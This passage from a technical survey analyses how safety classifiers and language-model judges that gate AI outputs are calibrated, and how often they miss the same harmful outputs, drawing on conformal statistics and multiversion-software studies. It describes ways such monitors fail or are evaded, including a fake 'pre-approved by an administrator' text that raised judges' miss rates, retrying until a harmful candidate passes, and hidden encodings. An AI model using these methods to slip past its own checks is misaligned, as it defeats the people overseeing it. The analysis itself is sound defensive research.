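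A third repair keeps the original rule but lowers the target to allow for the number of thresholds. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with m thresholds the expected loss exceeds α by an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, their bound on the excess is 1.8 percentage points with 10,000 prompts and 0.8 with 50,000. Corrections of this size are tolerable when the limit is 20%, but the first is larger than a limit of 1%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead bases the guarantee on stability, which is how little the loss changes when the operator adds or removes one labeled example.

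Classifiers that return only verdicts have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead varies the instructions given to a language model acting as a judge, to find a wording whose rate of missed attacks passes a statistical test. The search is harder because instructions, unlike thresholds, have no natural order from strict to lenient.

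### Comparing each output with known harmful ones

A calibration set can also put the classifiers on a common scale before the gate takes the maximum. Suppose the operator has m harmful outputs, z₁ to zₘ, typical of those the model produces. For a new candidate y, the conformal p-value from classifier k is

pₖ(y) = (1 + number of zⱼ with rₖ(zⱼ) ≤ rₖ(y)) / (m + 1).

*ConfHit* (2026) uses this standard formula in a study of computer-generated designs. A low p-value means that the candidate scores lower than almost every known harmful output, which is evidence that it is safe. If Classifier 1 gives the candidate 0.10 and 4 of 999 harmful examples score 0.10 or lower, the p-value is 0.005. If Classifier 2 gives it 0.30 and 19 of the examples score 0.30 or lower, the p-value is 0.02. The two p-values are comparable even if the classifiers use their scales differently.

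If y is itself harmful and exchangeable with the examples, its p-value from any one classifier is at or below a with probability at most a. Now let the gate pass a candidate only if every classifier's p-value is at most a. For a harmful candidate,

P(p₁ ≤ a and … and p_K ≤ a) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ a) ≤ a.

The first inequality holds because the p-values can all be low only if the first one is low. The joint miss rate is therefore at most a, however the classifiers depend on one another. With a at 1%, the gate blocks the candidate in the example because Classifier 2's p-value is too high.

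Having several classifiers does not lower the bound. Five copies of one classifier and five classifiers with unrelated errors both get a bound of a, although the true joint miss rate is about a in the first case and a⁵ in the second. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) notes the same range for gates in which any judge can block an action. If two judges each miss 1% of violations, together they may miss anything from none to 1%, and their separate miss rates do not determine where in that range the joint rate falls.

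If each of N candidates has a probability of at most a of being harmful and passing, the probability that at least one does so is at most N × a. With 20 candidates and a at 0.1%, the bound is 2%. Lowering it to 1% requires a to be 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 harmful examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that p-values computed from the same calibration set depend on one another. The bound N × a still holds, because it does not require independence.

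Without the multiplication, the 1% bound is not guaranteed to hold for the winner, because the system picked the winner for its low scores and it is therefore not exchangeable with ordinary harmful outputs. The operator can avoid the factor of N by again calibrating the whole procedure, with harmful winners as the examples. Ray proves a parallel result for agents that take H actions in a row. Limiting each action's miss rate to δ/H keeps the rate of unsafe episodes at or below δ, and calibrating on complete episodes gives the same guarantee without dividing by H.

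Certifying a very low rate of harmful releases takes many prompts even if only harmful examples are used, because those examples must be typical of the harmful choices the system makes. If 1 in 1,000 of the system's choices is harmful and the gate misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those, the overall rate is at most one in a million. Certifying that miss rate needs only 999 harmful examples, but finding them among the system's own choices takes about a million prompts. Examples written by testers are not necessarily typical just because they are harmful.

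Ray's experiment shows that a threshold set from few harmful examples can block most harmless instructions. It tested 23 judges on 132 instructions for an AI agent, 35 of them harmful, and repeatedly used half of the data to set each judge's threshold. At a limit of 5% on missed violations, every judge's threshold had to block everything, because half of the data contains only 17 or 18 harmful examples and at least 19 are needed before the threshold can let anything through. At a limit of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

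### How often the gate must abstain

If the system would often choose something harmful without a gate, a low limit forces it to abstain often, however good the classifiers are. Let μ be the share of prompts for which the chosen candidate is harmful, and let q be the share for which the gate releases it. Suppose the operator wants at most a share α of the released outputs to be harmful. The harmful choices that the gate releases are then at most αq of all prompts. The harmful choices that it blocks are at most 1 − q, because that is everything it blocks. Together these make up μ, so

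μ ≤ αq + (1 − q), and the abstention rate is 1 − q ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte derives this floor and shows that a gate can reach it only if every output it blocks is harmful. If 20% of chosen outputs are harmful and the limit is 1%, the gate must abstain on at least 19.2% of prompts. Kotte's tests measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and the floor was often too high to be practical. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% limit required them to decline at least 78% of the questions. With limits from 5% to 20%, the most successful of three statistical tests certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and limit.

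For a release gate, μ is the risk of the candidate the system chooses, not of a typical output. Choosing well among several candidates can lower μ, which also lowers the floor. But if a share u of prompts yields only harmful candidates, μ cannot be lower than u. The floor is then at least (u − α)/(1 − α), and only a safer generating model can reduce that minimum.

### Harm per prompt and harm per released output

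The threshold rule limits harmful releases as a share of all prompts, with abstentions counted as harmless. The abstention floor concerns the share of released outputs that are harmful. These two shares can differ widely when a system abstains often. Suppose a gate releases an output for 2,000 of 10,000 prompts, and 80 of those outputs are harmful. The rate over all prompts is 0.8%, which meets a limit of 1%, but 4% of the answers users receive are harmful.

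The rate of harmful releases over all prompts is suited to estimating the total harm a service causes, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate among released outputs. A poor gate could still meet a limit on the rate over all prompts if it blocked nearly every safe output and released a few harmful ones.

Limiting the rate of unsafe outputs among those released is harder, because this rate can fall when a higher threshold admits many safe outputs. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) rewrites the limit, α, as a condition on an average loss. Each released error counts as 1 − α, each released correct answer as −α, and each abstention as 0. The average is at or below zero exactly when errors make up at most α of the released answers. Releasing another correct answer lowers the average and releasing another error raises it, so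 the loss is not monotone in the threshold.

Lin and Dong therefore apply the envelope to the average instead of to each example. This is less strict, but the guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a target error rate of 15%, their system answered 46% of the questions on one benchmark and 59% on another, and 14.3% and 13.8% of those answers were wrong. A method based on confidence bounds answered a smaller share of the questions, by 6 to 7 percentage points. For a limit on harm, the more cautious guarantee of learn-then-test is probably worth those extra abstentions.

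### Changed prompts, attackers and faulty labels

Every guarantee so far assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. If the calibration prompts come independently from one distribution and users' prompts come from another, the expected rate of harmful releases can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. With a 1% limit and a distance of 5 percentage points, the expected rate could reach 6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a looser bound that also covers calibration prompts from several different distributions.

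Weighting the calibration examples can correct for a change in the mix of prompts. If medical questions become three times as common, each medical question in the calibration set gets three times the weight. The new prompt also has a weight, and if that weight alone exceeds a share α of the total, no threshold satisfies the rule and the system abstains. Abstaining is sensible for a kind of prompt that the calibration set hardly covers. But the operator has to know or estimate the weights, and the correction assumes that a given prompt is as likely to lead to a harmful choice as before.

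Without such a correction, a change of data can make the limit fail. Kotte set thresholds on one data set and applied them to another where the models' error rate was above the limit. The error rate among released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help at any adjustment speed Kotte tried, although it did help when the data changed gradually. A separate monitor that received feedback on whether each answer was correct rightly certified none of the 16 transfers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses another method that adjusts as it goes and controls the long-run average risk without assumptions about the data. Such methods need feedback on outcomes, which for a dangerous output may arrive after the harm has occurred.

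An attacker is worse than a gradual change because they look for prompts on which the gate fails. A system that always releases something harmful on 1% of prompts, and never on the rest, meets a 1% limit on average, but anyone who finds one of those prompts can use it repeatedly.

Attackers can also change the classifiers' input. Ray added a fixed 16-token text to the harmful instructions, presenting the request as pre-approved by an administrator. With the threshold held at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, calibrating to a − η instead of a restores the guarantee. Few operators could establish such an η for attacks nobody has yet invented. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a related method that calibrates on the worst result over a specified set of changes to the input, which protects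 only against those changes.

The labels can be wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied systems that translate questions into database queries and abstain when unsure. A query is usually labelled correct if it returns the expected result on a single database, which lets some wrong queries through. They used such labels to calibrate two models to an error limit of 10%, counting abstentions as harmless. When two experts judged the answers without seeing the automatic labels, the error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. A stricter automatic check, which ran each query on several databases, also disagreed with the experts, rejecting many acceptable answers and passing some wrong ones.

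If a language model labels the calibration set, its errors can make a release gate look safer than it is. The effect is small if the errors are unrelated to the classifiers' scores. For example, if the model misses one harmful output in five at random, a measured rate of harmful releases of 1% means a true rate of about 1.25%. The effect is larger if the model mostly misses the same harmful outputs as the classifiers, because those are the ones the gate releases. If it identifies only 9 of 30 harmful releases among 999 prompts, the gate will appear to meet a 1% limit when the true rate is about 3%. The best check is to have people relabel a sample of the outputs that the gate would release, since a sample of all outputs would contain few of these errors.

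A guarantee can even be defined entirely by another model's scores. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use conformal risk control to decide when a helpful model may act alone and when it must defer to a more cautious "guardian". They measure loss using the guardian's scores, so if the guardian is a model, the limit on loss is only as meaningful as that model's assessment of harm.

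### What several classifiers add to a calibrated gate

When prompts are familiar and labels are good, calibration already accounts for the errors that classifiers share. If all of them miss the same harmful outputs, those outputs appear as harmful releases in the calibration set, and calibration lowers the threshold until few enough remain. A gate with one classifier can therefore meet the same 1% limit as a gate with five. Adding classifiers may let the gate abstain less often, but it does not make the limit safer.

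Using several classifiers improves safety mainly by protecting against harmful outputs unlike those in the calibration set. The miss rate for a new kind of harmful output can't be estimated from that set, so protection depends on at least one classifier scoring it high enough to block it. Calibrating the threshold for the maximum score to a fixed limit on harmful releases removes part of this protection. Adding a classifier usually reduces harmful releases at a given threshold, so the rule then permits a higher threshold, which makes each classifier's own check less strict.

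Requiring every p-value to be at most a preserves more of the protection that comes from using several classifiers, because each classifier has to meet the limit alone. If a new kind of attack fools every classifier but one, and that one still scores the harmful outputs at least as high as it scored the old examples, the joint miss rate is still at most a. But the rule causes more abstention on familiar prompts, and the extra abstention brings no benefit if the attack fools all the classifiers together.

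## What shared errors do to the joint miss rate

The separate miss rates of several classifiers set limits on their joint miss rate. Its value within those limits depends on how often the classifiers miss the same outputs.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Write m for the joint miss rate and mₖ for the share of harmful outputs that classifier k misses. Any output that all K classifiers miss is one that the best classifier misses, so m cannot exceed the lowest mₖ. The lower limit comes from counting catches. Classifier k catches a share 1 − mₖ, and the set cannot catch more than the sum of these shares, so everything beyond that sum gets through. Therefore

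max(0, Σₖ mₖ − (K − 1)) ≤ m ≤ minₖ mₖ.

At fixed thresholds, a set of classifiers never misses more harmful outputs than its best member does, but it may miss just as many. The lowest possible joint miss rate is zero for most sets of reasonably good classifiers, but an attack can raise it. If an attack makes each of three classifiers miss 80% of harmful outputs, at least 40% will get past all three, however different the classifiers are.

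If an operator raises the thresholds to add another classifier, the joint miss rate can exceed the original classifier's miss rate, despite the upper limit. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, raising the thresholds increased each classifier's miss rate from 63% to 72%. If both classifiers miss the same harmful outputs, the pair misses 72% of them, compared with 63% for one classifier at the original threshold.

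### Correlation between two classifiers

Engineers met this problem decades ago in systems that run several separately written programs side by side. *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), a review of that research, describes a power plant with two programs, either of which can order a shutdown whatever the other does. This is the same rule as a veto, and it fails only when both programs fail at once. The probability of that is the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance between the failures. For two classifiers whose misses have correlation ρ, this gives

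m = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) ).

Shared errors raise the joint miss rate, but they also reduce the share of safe outputs that the gate blocks. If two classifiers wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of safe outputs, a veto by either one blocks f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both flag, and the same formula gives this overlap. The table shows both effects for two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful outputs and flag 10% of safe ones.

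| Correlation | Harmful outputs that both miss | Safe outputs that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 16.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Two classifiers' errors can be more or less correlated on harmful outputs than on safe ones. An ideal pair would wrongly flag the same safe outputs and miss different harmful ones.

A small correlation between misses raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the classifiers rarely miss. If each misses 1% and the correlation is 0.1, they jointly miss 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. Even a moderate correlation can mean that the misses overlap completely. If one classifier misses 5% and the other 20%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.46, and at that value the weaker classifier misses everything the better one misses.

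### Misses that every classifier makes

Suppose each classifier misses 10% of harmful outputs, and 3 of those 10 percentage points are outputs that every classifier misses, perhaps because they hide instructions in a code that none can read. The classifiers err independently on everything else. With p for each classifier's miss rate and c for the common part,

m = c + (1 − c) ((p − c) / (1 − c))ᴷ.

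Two classifiers jointly miss 3.5% of harmful outputs and three miss 3.04%, compared with 1% and 0.1% if their errors were independent. Adding more classifiers cannot bring the rate below 3%. If the system keeps generating harmful candidates until one passes, one gets past three classifiers within 20 attempts up to 46% of the time, by the retry formula given earlier, compared with 2% under independence.

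Improving the individual classifiers lowers the joint miss rate only slightly unless it removes misses they share. Halving the 7 points of misses specific to each classifier lowers the pair's joint rate from 3.5% to 3.1%, while halving the 3 points they share lowers it to 2.0%.

### Outputs that are hard for most classifiers

Classifiers can miss the same outputs even if they have no fault in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this happens with independently written programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so the programs tend to fail on the same ones.

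Applied to classifiers, the model starts from a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a classifier drawn at random from some population misses the harmful output x. Suppose that classifiers err independently on any given output. All K then miss x with probability θ(x)ᴷ, and the joint miss rate is the average of this over harmful outputs. For two classifiers,

m = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate under independence. The variance is never negative, so variation in difficulty can only raise the joint miss rate.

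For example, suppose 10% of harmful outputs are hard, with a miss probability of θ = 0.82 for each classifier, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.02. Each classifier misses 10% on average, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10. Two classifiers jointly miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8%, and ten still jointly miss 1.4%. An output that one classifier misses is probably hard, because 82% of misses fall on hard outputs, so the chance that the next classifier also misses it rises from 10% to 68%.

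Independence holds only if every output is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. The common-cause example is a special case of their model, with θ = 1 for 3% of outputs. As an operator adds classifiers with a veto, the joint miss rate falls towards the share of outputs with θ = 1, because some classifier will eventually catch even an output that 82% of classifiers miss. A majority vote among many classifiers still misses the whole 10% of hard outputs in the example, because most classifiers miss each one.

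The model assumes that all the classifiers come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different development method with its own difficulties. For classifiers built by methods A and B, the joint miss rate is

m = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair has a lower joint miss rate than independent classifiers would. If 10% of outputs are hard for each of A and B, as before, but none are hard for both, they jointly miss only 0.36%. If half of their hard outputs coincide, they miss 3.6%. *Modelling software design diversity* finds no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so an engineer should measure it.

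A different kind of classifier can be worth adding even if it is much less accurate. Suppose B misses half of all harmful outputs, regardless of how hard they are for A. A and B then jointly miss 5%, while two classifiers of type A miss 6.8%. If B missed 70%, the mixed pair would miss 7%, slightly more than the two of type A. When several methods produce equally good programs, Littlewood and Miller's results favor dividing the programs as evenly as possible among the methods. With five programs and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

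These theories concern programs, but *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* finds that many of their results also hold for combinations of fault-finding methods, which are much closer to a set of safety classifiers. Difficulty is also easier to estimate for classifiers than for programs. To estimate it for programs, Bishop and van der Meulen needed more than six thousand programs written to one specification in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*. An engineer can run existing classifiers on one set of labeled harmful outputs and count how many miss each output, although the result describes only classifiers like those tested.

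### Programs written independently

The best-known test of independence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities, working separately, to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

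Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed all of those and 613 others, so the pair had as many joint failures as their individual failure counts allowed. Giving either program a veto over the other would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures, although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.59.

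About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to an unclear specification.

Some supporters of the method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already warned that the result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show that using several versions is useless. According to the review, systems that took a majority vote among three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

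Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The study combined models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many programs in different languages failed on the same inputs, often because they used one way of drawing a circle around three points where another was required. Changing the language or the coding tool therefore did not reliably change the errors.

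Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A single program that failed 10,469 times accounted for more than half of the 387, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found shared errors across a wider range of tasks. On 224 programming problems, votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the reliability improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

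Testing cannot easily rule out a rare fault that classifiers share. If two classifiers each miss 0.1% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, both will miss the same output one time in a million. A shared fault affecting one harmful output in 10,000 would make the joint miss rate about 100 times higher, yet an operator would need to test about 30,000 harmful examples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates claimed for extremely reliable software.

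### A model with one shared factor

Difficulty usually varies by degree instead of falling into two classes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe the shared errors of language models with a Gaussian copula, a way of linking events through normally distributed variables. In its simplest form, classifier k has a hidden score

Zₖ = √γ U + √(1 − γ) ξₖ.

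Here U is a factor that all the classifiers share, such as how well an output is disguised, and ξₖ is specific to classifier k. U and the ξₖ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Classifier k misses the output if Zₖ falls below a cutoff set to match its miss rate. γ is the correlation between the classifiers' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between their misses. With a miss rate of 10%, for example, a γ of 0.55 produces a correlation of only about 0.28 between misses.

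Turkmen and colleagues fitted a more flexible version, with a separate correlation for each pair of models, to 12 language models answering true-or-false medical questions. The hidden correlations averaged 0.55, ranging from about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and from 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The fitted copula also closely reproduced how often a given number of models were wrong on the same question, which matching the correlations between pairs would not guarantee.

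The next table compares joint miss rates under the different assumptions. Each classifier has a 10% miss rate in every row. The γ of 0.55 in the last row is illustrative because it comes from medical questions rather than safety classifiers.

| How the classifiers err | 2 classifiers | 3 classifiers | 5 classifiers | 10 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | Almost 0% |
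| 3 points in common | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% hard, 90% easy | 6.8% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| One shared factor | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Two classifiers have almost the same joint miss rate whether they have 3 percentage points of misses in common or one shared factor, but for ten classifiers the rate is more than ten times as high with the common misses. An operator who measures only pairs therefore cannot predict how a large set will perform. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. The copula may be too optimistic if some harmful outputs are unreadable to every classifier, because it includes no outputs that all possible classifiers are certain to miss.

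Turkmen and colleagues prove that shared errors also limit the joint accuracy of any number of models, however their answers are combined. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and γ is 0.55, the joint error rate cannot fall below 4.2%. This limit covers misses and false flags together, so a veto can still reduce misses further, but it does so by wrongly flagging more safe outputs. With the same γ, ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 10% of safe outputs would together flag 38% of them, compared with 65% if their errors were independent. Even with shared errors, that share approaches 100% as more classifiers are added.

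### Choosing classifiers by what they add

Shared errors also affect which classifiers an engineer should combine. Turkmen and colleagues choose models one at a time, each time adding the one that provides the most new information about the correct answer. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the correct answer, Xⱼ model j's answer, and Eⱼ whether that answer is wrong, with S standing for the models already chosen. If errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct, the information that model j adds is

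I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes repeating the outputs of models already chosen. The last term rewards related errors, because a rule fitted to the errors certain models make together can sometimes recover the correct answer from the pattern.

On the medical questions, the method chose five models from four developers and was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the error rate with six models was 14.1%, compared with 14.9%. These gains are small, and accuracy fell with larger sets, partly because the method has to learn how to interpret each combination of answers. Twelve models can produce 4,096 combinations, and the medical data had only about 6,700 questions to learn from.

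A release gate should not adopt this criterion unchanged. A veto does not use patterns in the classifiers' errors, so related misses only hurt it, and the method treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad. An engineer could still add classifiers one at a time, but choose the one that catches the most harmful outputs that the current set passes, subject to a limit on false flags. Few labeled outputs would help with that choice. If the current set misses 1% of 1,000 harmful examples, only ten remain for comparing the next candidates.

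## How often safety classifiers and language-model judges fail together

Measuring how often real classifiers miss the same harmful outputs requires running them all on one set of examples and counting the misses they share. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for gates that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. These gates judge one action at a time instead of choosing among candidates, so applying the results to a release gate is an inference.

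### One set of rules and four judges

Yang used 1,119 labeled actions from three collections. A gate should block 560 of them, allow 379, and only warn about the other 180, which Yang left out of the error counts. Five checkers judged every action. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checkers, so the results do not show how well the gates would work against an attacker.

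Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions). The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, yet only 1.3% (7 actions) were missed by both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

The correlation between Haiku's misses and Opus's was about 0.43, using the formula for two classifiers given earlier. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.60 across all six pairs of judges, and was between −0.04 and 0.04 when the rules were paired with each judge.

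If harmful outputs got past the checkers at these rates, a system that retried, generating up to 20 harmful candidates, would release one up to 65% of the time with Haiku and Opus as checkers, and up to 22% of the time with the rules and Opus.

Seven joint misses are too few to prove that the rules and the judges err independently. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus is 0.5% to 2.6%. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed Yang's main test for near-independence, and Yang concludes only that the study detected no correlation between them.

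### Equivalent independent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent checkers that would produce it. For K checkers with miss rates m₁ to m_K and a joint miss rate m,

g = (m₁ × … × m_K)^(1/K) and n = ln m / ln g.

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, and n is the exponent for which gⁿ = m. If the checkers err independently, n equals K. For Haiku and Opus, n is about 1.3, so on this scale the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have. For the rules and Opus, n is about 2.1, which is above 2 because they shared slightly fewer misses than independence predicts.

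The lowest possible n is 1 when the miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions, would score at least 1.83 with any judge, even if it also missed every action the judge missed. Its measured scores of 1.91 to 1.97 therefore provide almost no information about independence. A high n also doesn't mean the checkers are accurate, since two poor checkers with unrelated errors score 2.

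A checker could also escalate an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. An escalation counts as a catch in the figures so far but as a miss in the table.

| Checkers | If misses overlap completely | Measured | If misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 2 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.01 to 1.09 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 2 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.13 | 1.46 | 3 |
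| All four judges | 1.13 | 1.65 | 4 |
| Rules and all four judges | 1.14 | 2.77 | 5 |

If escalations count as catches, the figures are 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and 1.80 to 2.13 for the rules and one judge. The last row of the table is very uncertain because it is based on only two joint misses.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections. Pairing it with the other judges gave scores of 1.26 to 1.34, and pairing it with the rules gave 1.83.

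The pattern held when the judges changed. An older version of Opus had answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions in the main experiment, so Yang repeated the experiment with fixed versions of all three Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, but it wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 safe actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Two judges together still scored only 1.20 to 1.37, and the rules combined with one judge scored 1.88 to 2.18. Engineers should therefore expect the separate error rates they measure to change, but the advantage of combining different kinds of checker looks more stable.

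### What a fourth judge adds

With escalations counted as misses, all three Claude judges missed the same 32 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rules caught 28. Yang repeated the comparison for every trio of the four judges. The trios missed 98 actions in total, counting an action once for each trio that missed it. The rules caught 86 of these, and the judge left out of each trio caught 22 in total.

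All four judges together missed 19 actions. The rules combined with any single judge missed between 7 and 14, depending on the judge. On these actions, an operator would have been safer using the rules and one judge than using all four judges, and would have run one model instead of four.

A checker's own accuracy was a poor predictor of what it added to the judges. Yang tested extra rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But they caught nothing that any trio of judges had missed, because the judges already caught the same actions. The list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet it caught 9 of the 98. This supports the earlier advice to choose each new classifier by which of the current set's misses it catches.

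Different kinds of checker can still wrongly flag the same actions. Of 246 safe actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17, including 6 that both flagged. A veto by either would have blocked 28 safe actions, compared with about 33 if their false flags had been independent. The other four judges shared at most one false flag with the rules.

### How to score an escalation

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other checkers escalated between 2 and 17. Its miss rate was 1.4% if an escalation counts as a catch, which made it by far the best judge, but 9.8% if an escalation counts as a miss, about the same as the others.

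Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether escalations counted as catches, and counting them favored GPT-5.5 each time. For example, with escalations counted, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 of the 26 actions that the three Claude judges missed, almost as many as the 22 that the rules caught, but 8 of those 21 were escalations.

Either scoring rule can be right for a release gate. An escalation is a catch if the system holds the output until a human reviewer decides, and a miss if no reviewer is available and the system releases the output anyway.

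### Rules on unfamiliar actions

The rules did well partly because their developers had tuned them on the first collection of actions and had added missing rules while building the second. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. In the third, which covered subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud services and databases, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87).

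A checker can be independent of a judge and still be weak. If their errors are unrelated, rules that miss 6% of dangerous actions will catch 94% of the ones the judge misses, but rules that miss 53% will catch only about half.

Yang also tested the checkers on 558 risky code snippets from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark built by another team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from 0% for complete overlap to 100% for independence, the rules and a judge now scored a little under 50%, while pairs of judges scored only 11% to 19%. Combining the rules with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but most of these snippets got past every checker.

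Text patterns would probably be less useful in a gate for written answers, because harmful advice can be written in ordinary words. Dangerous commands often contain recognizable strings, such as the name of a function that deletes files. The more useful lesson is to combine classifiers that work differently, as Anthropic did with its probe and external classifier.

### Seven safeguards around one model

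*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studies a stack of seven safeguards around the language model Vicuna-7B, including two text filters, a guard model and two probes of Vicuna's internal activations. It distinguishes three meanings of "failing together": failing on the same harmful requests when attackers write different prompts for each safeguard, failing on exactly the same prompt, and letting an attack through the complete stack. The joint miss rate concerns failures on the same output, so measuring it directly requires giving every classifier the same outputs.

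Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on 100 harmful requests, with separate prompts for each safeguard. Failures were correlated at between 0.49 and 0.65 for pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because when they repeated the same attack on the model with no safeguards, the successes of two runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

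The safeguards therefore failed on many of the same requests, but the study could not show that the safeguards caused the overlap. Some requests were more likely than others to get a harmful answer from the model. The correlations between safeguards would not have revealed this explanation on their own.

When every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts, leaving too few failures for a correlation to be informative. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless each safeguard's miss rate is also reported.

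Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how many attacks would get through the complete stack. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks. The estimate from separate tests was 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed. The best of the six let through 65% alone.

The error was larger for harmless requests. When tested separately, the seven safeguards between them refused 60% of 100 harmless requests, but the complete stack refused 83%. Even if the safeguards' refusals had been independent, the rate would have been only 81%. On another 400 harmless requests, the estimate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model produced its answer, which caused refusals that no safeguard caused alone.

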